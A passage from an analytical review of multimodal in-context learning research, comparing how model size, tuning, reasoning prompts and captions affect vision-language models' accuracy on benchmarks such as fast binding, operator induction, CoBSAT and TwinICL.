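On fast binding, the two IDEFICS models are only 3 points apart, which is less than the error of a test with 200 questions. The 80B model is larger than LLaVA-OneVision-72B but reaches only 62.5%, not far above the chance level of 50%, so a very large model can also fail at this task. On Fast Matching, the 80B model gains 25.6 points over the smaller one, but its score of 25.6% is well below chance, so it may only be giving more valid answers.

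On the interleaved operator puzzles, one demonstration raises the 80B IDEFICS model's score from 25.0% to 36.7% but lowers the 9B model's from 15.0% to 5.6%. The 80B model's score then falls with every further demonstration, to 20.0%. A model that always added would score about 38%, so even the 80B model's best result doesn't show that it inferred the operator.

In the VILA family, the smaller model has the better few-shot gain on four of the five tasks with scores for both. Much of this comes from their different scores without demonstrations. On the operator puzzles, VILA-7B started at 28.3% and VILA-2.7B at 16.7%, so the larger model's score could fall further. But VILA-2.7B also scored higher on these puzzles with demonstrations, 11.7% to 8.3%, and on fast binding with two pictures per name, 50.3% to 38.2%. Neither model beat chance on binding, so the smaller one may simply have started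 using the invented names sooner.

SEED-LLaMA models can produce images and come in sizes of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Zong and colleagues gave them the four tasks that LLaVA-OneVision can't do, and had another model judge whether each picture was right. In CoBSAT, the demonstrations pair words with pictures that share an unstated property. Every animal might stand in front of a glacier, for instance, and the model has to draw a new animal with the same background. In Fast Counting, an invented word stands for a number, so "perpo dogs" might mean two dogs. Fast Attribute Matching uses invented words for properties such as colour.

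| Task | 8B: none → most shots | 14B: none → most shots |
|---|---|---|
| Fast binding, with pictures as answers | 0.0 → 16.5 | 0.8 → 21.0 |
| CoBSAT, whole picture right | 0.5 → 33.7 | 5.5 → 43.8 |
| CoBSAT, unstated property right | 8.0 → 56.0 | 15.2 → 57.2 |
| CoBSAT, named object right | 12.3 → 63.3 | 82.7 → 80.8 |
| Fast Counting | 34.2 → 56.7 | 41.3 → 37.6 |
| Fast Attribute Matching | 21.0 → 32.2 | 22.4 → 35.6 |

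*Accuracy in per cent, from Zong and colleagues.*

On CoBSAT the larger model (14B) finishes 10 points ahead, and its gain is 5 points larger. The two parts of the task are also scored separately. Both models get the unstated property, which they have to learn from the demonstrations, right in about 57% of pictures. The 14B model scores higher overall because it is better at drawing the object named in the prompt, which it could already do without demonstrations. Its lead on whole pictures is therefore not evidence of better in-context learning.

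Fast Counting shows the opposite pattern, as the 8B model gains a lot and the 14B loses a little. That test has only 40 questions, so the 19-point difference in final scores is less than two standard errors.

### Models of the same size

If all multimodal models shared one size threshold, models of about the same size should succeed or fail together. Zong and colleagues tested enough models to check this.

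| Model | Size | Fast binding | Fast Matching | Operator Induction | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Vision | 4B | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.4 | 34.5 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5 | 7B | 91.0 | 46.8 | 41.7 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7B | 49.5 | 50.0 | 45.6 | 38.2 |
| VILA | 7B | 38.2 | 49.9 | 28.3 | 34.3 |
| IDEFICS2 | 8B | 61.5 | 25.2 | 47.2 | 51.5 |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 8B | 84.3 | 51.1 | 16.7 | 40.2 |
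| Emu2-Chat | 34B | 29.3 | 40.2 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 72B | 98.7 | 70.3 | 75.6 | 42.3 |
| IDEFICS | 80B | 62.5 | 28.3 | 21.7 | 32.4 |

*Best accuracy at any number of shots, in per cent.*

The five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters score between 38% and 91% on fast binding. InternLM-XComposer2.5 comes close to the 72B LLaVA-OneVision model, and Mantis-Idefics2 reaches 84.3% with four pictures per name but only 76.0% with five. Both beat IDEFICS-80B and the 34-billion-parameter Emu2-Chat by a wide margin. No single size threshold for binding fits these results, because it would have to be below 7 billion parameters for InternLM-XComposer2.5, above 7 billion for LLaVA-OneVision, and around 80 billion or higher for IDEFICS.

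The models rank differently on the other tasks. InternLM-XComposer2.5 counts better than every larger model in the table. Phi-3-Vision, the smallest, is at chance on binding but second only to LLaVA-OneVision-72B on the operator puzzles. It solved none of the puzzles without demonstrations, then 42.2%, 45.6%, 51.7% and 54.4% as the number of demonstrations rose. These last four scores are all higher than a model would get by always adding, so this 4-billion-parameter model seems to have learned something about the operator from images. Its scores also rise more steadily than those of the 72B model.

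Fast Matching is the exception, since LLaVA-OneVision-72B is the only model in the table that clearly passes 50% on it. GPT-4V, whose size OpenAI has not published, reached 58.3%. This task comes closest to requiring a large model across families, but the larger IDEFICS and Emu2-Chat models also fail it, and all these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Mantis-Idefics2 is IDEFICS2-8B with further instruction tuning on prompts that contain several images, so comparing the two shows the effect of that tuning at a fixed size. With four pictures per name, fast binding rose from 61.5% to 84.3%. But with eight demonstrations, Operator Induction fell from 47.2% to 16.1% and counting from 51.5% to 21.7%. Further tuning can evidently move a model from near chance to clear success on one task while making it worse at others. A different training recipe could therefore narrow or widen the gap between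 LLaVA-OneVision's 7B and 72B models.

Zong and colleagues found no clear difference between the two main ways of connecting a vision encoder to a language model. Newer models tended to do better than older ones, though GPT-4V was an early exception, so comparing a 2023 model with a 2024 model partly measures a year of progress.

More demonstrations didn't make up for small size. Zong and colleagues gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters up to 64 demonstrations, eight times the usual maximum. On Operator Induction, none scored above 20% with 16 or more demonstrations, and InternLM-XComposer2, which had reached 40.0% with one or two, scored zero. But IDEFICS-9B kept improving at reading text, from 28.0% with eight demonstrations to 33.5% with 64.

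### Newer families

*TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent families, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, on 38 small tasks. In each task, a hidden rule turns a row of simple shapes into an answer, for example by naming the second of five shapes, counting the shapes or reversing their order. The prompt contains up to 16 solved examples and a new row, with no instruction. Every prompt has two versions, which are identical except that one shows the rows as pictures and the other lists the shape names. The text version therefore measures how well a model can learn the same rule without having to interpret images.

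| Model | All tasks, text | All tasks, images | Selection, images | Counting, images | Rearranging, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 42 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 61 | 40 | 52 | 73 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 49 | 37 | 48 | 72 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 41 | 26 | 34 | 50 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 59 | 30 | 40 | 68 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68 | 39 | 60 | 69 | 16 |

*Accuracy in per cent with 16 shots. The averages over all tasks are calculated from the results of Xue and colleagues for each type of task.*

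Without demonstrations or a stated rule, a row of shapes doesn't show a model what to answer, so these accuracies should be close to few-shot gains. Some of each score could still come from lucky guesses. Naming a random shape from a row of five would be right 20% of the time, not far below the smallest models' results on selection.

In both families, larger language models are better at finding the rule, but much of that improvement is lost when the examples are images. From the smallest model to the largest dense one, text accuracy rises by 19 points in Qwen3.5 and 28 in Gemma 4, while image accuracy rises by 11 and 13. The gap between text and image accuracy widens from 12 to 21 points in Qwen3.5 and from 15 to 29 in Gemma 4.

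The pattern also differs by task. Counting is already at 70% in the 4B Qwen model and hardly improves with size. Deciding whether two neighbouring shapes match stays near 50% even in text, with no visible benefit from a larger model. Rearranging looks most like an ability that appears with size, since Gemma 4 goes from 2% to 16%. But most of these answers list five or seven shapes, all of which must be right. If each of seven shapes were right independently, 56% accuracy per shape would give 2% and 77% would give 16%. Three models per family, two of them close in total size, are also too few to show a threshold.

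The mixture-of-experts models give conflicting evidence on whether total or activated parameters matter more. On images, Gemma 4 26B-A4B is closer to the small Gemma 4 model than to the 31B model, as would be expected if activated parameters mattered more. But Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates even fewer parameters, comes close to the dense 27B model.

Fast binding doesn't require many activated parameters, at least when the prompt lists the names. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B activates only 3 billion parameters per token, and it scored 98.5% in the five-name test by Huang, Wang and colleagues.

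### What a strong model can do with help

Xue and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since overtaken by newer ones, on five of their tasks that had proved especially hard with images. They first stated the rule and showed a single row, so the models didn't have to learn the rule from examples. GPT-5.4 scored 100% in text and 81.0% with images, while the Qwen model scored 97.6% and 45.4%. With images, the models therefore made many errors in seeing the shapes or applying a rule they had been given, and a test of in-context learning would count those errors as failures to learn.

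They then removed the rule, gave 16 demonstrations and added help in three steps. They first told the model to look for the rule that the examples share, then let it reason before answering, and then gave it a correct caption for each image.

| | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 67.8 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 38.2 |
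| With an instruction to find the rule | 84.2 | 73.6 | 65.8 | 34.2 |
| With reasoning as well | 100.0 | 99.0 | 94.6 | 61.8 |
| With captions as well | – | 100.0 | – | 97.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent on five tasks.*

GPT-5.4 got almost everything right from the images alone when it had the instruction and could reason. Without either, after seeing 16 examples, it correctly named the second of five shapes only 20% of the time from images and 27% from text. The rule is simple and the model is strong, so these low scores can't reflect a lack of capacity. The Qwen model also needed captions, which suggests that its main remaining weakness is visual perception.

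For the Qwen model, the instruction and the reasoning each lowered image accuracy when used alone but raised it when used together. A researcher who tried only one of them could wrongly conclude that the model was too small for the task.

Reasoning helped the older models much less. Zong and colleagues asked Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 to analyse the demonstrations before answering, and found no consistent improvement across tasks. With eight demonstrations, this prompt lowered InternLM-XComposer2's score on Operator Induction from 28.9% to 5.0% but raised its counting score from 22.8% to 27.0%. Their main comparison of LLaVA-OneVision sizes used only direct answers, so the gap they found between 7B and 72B applies to models that answer without reasoning first.
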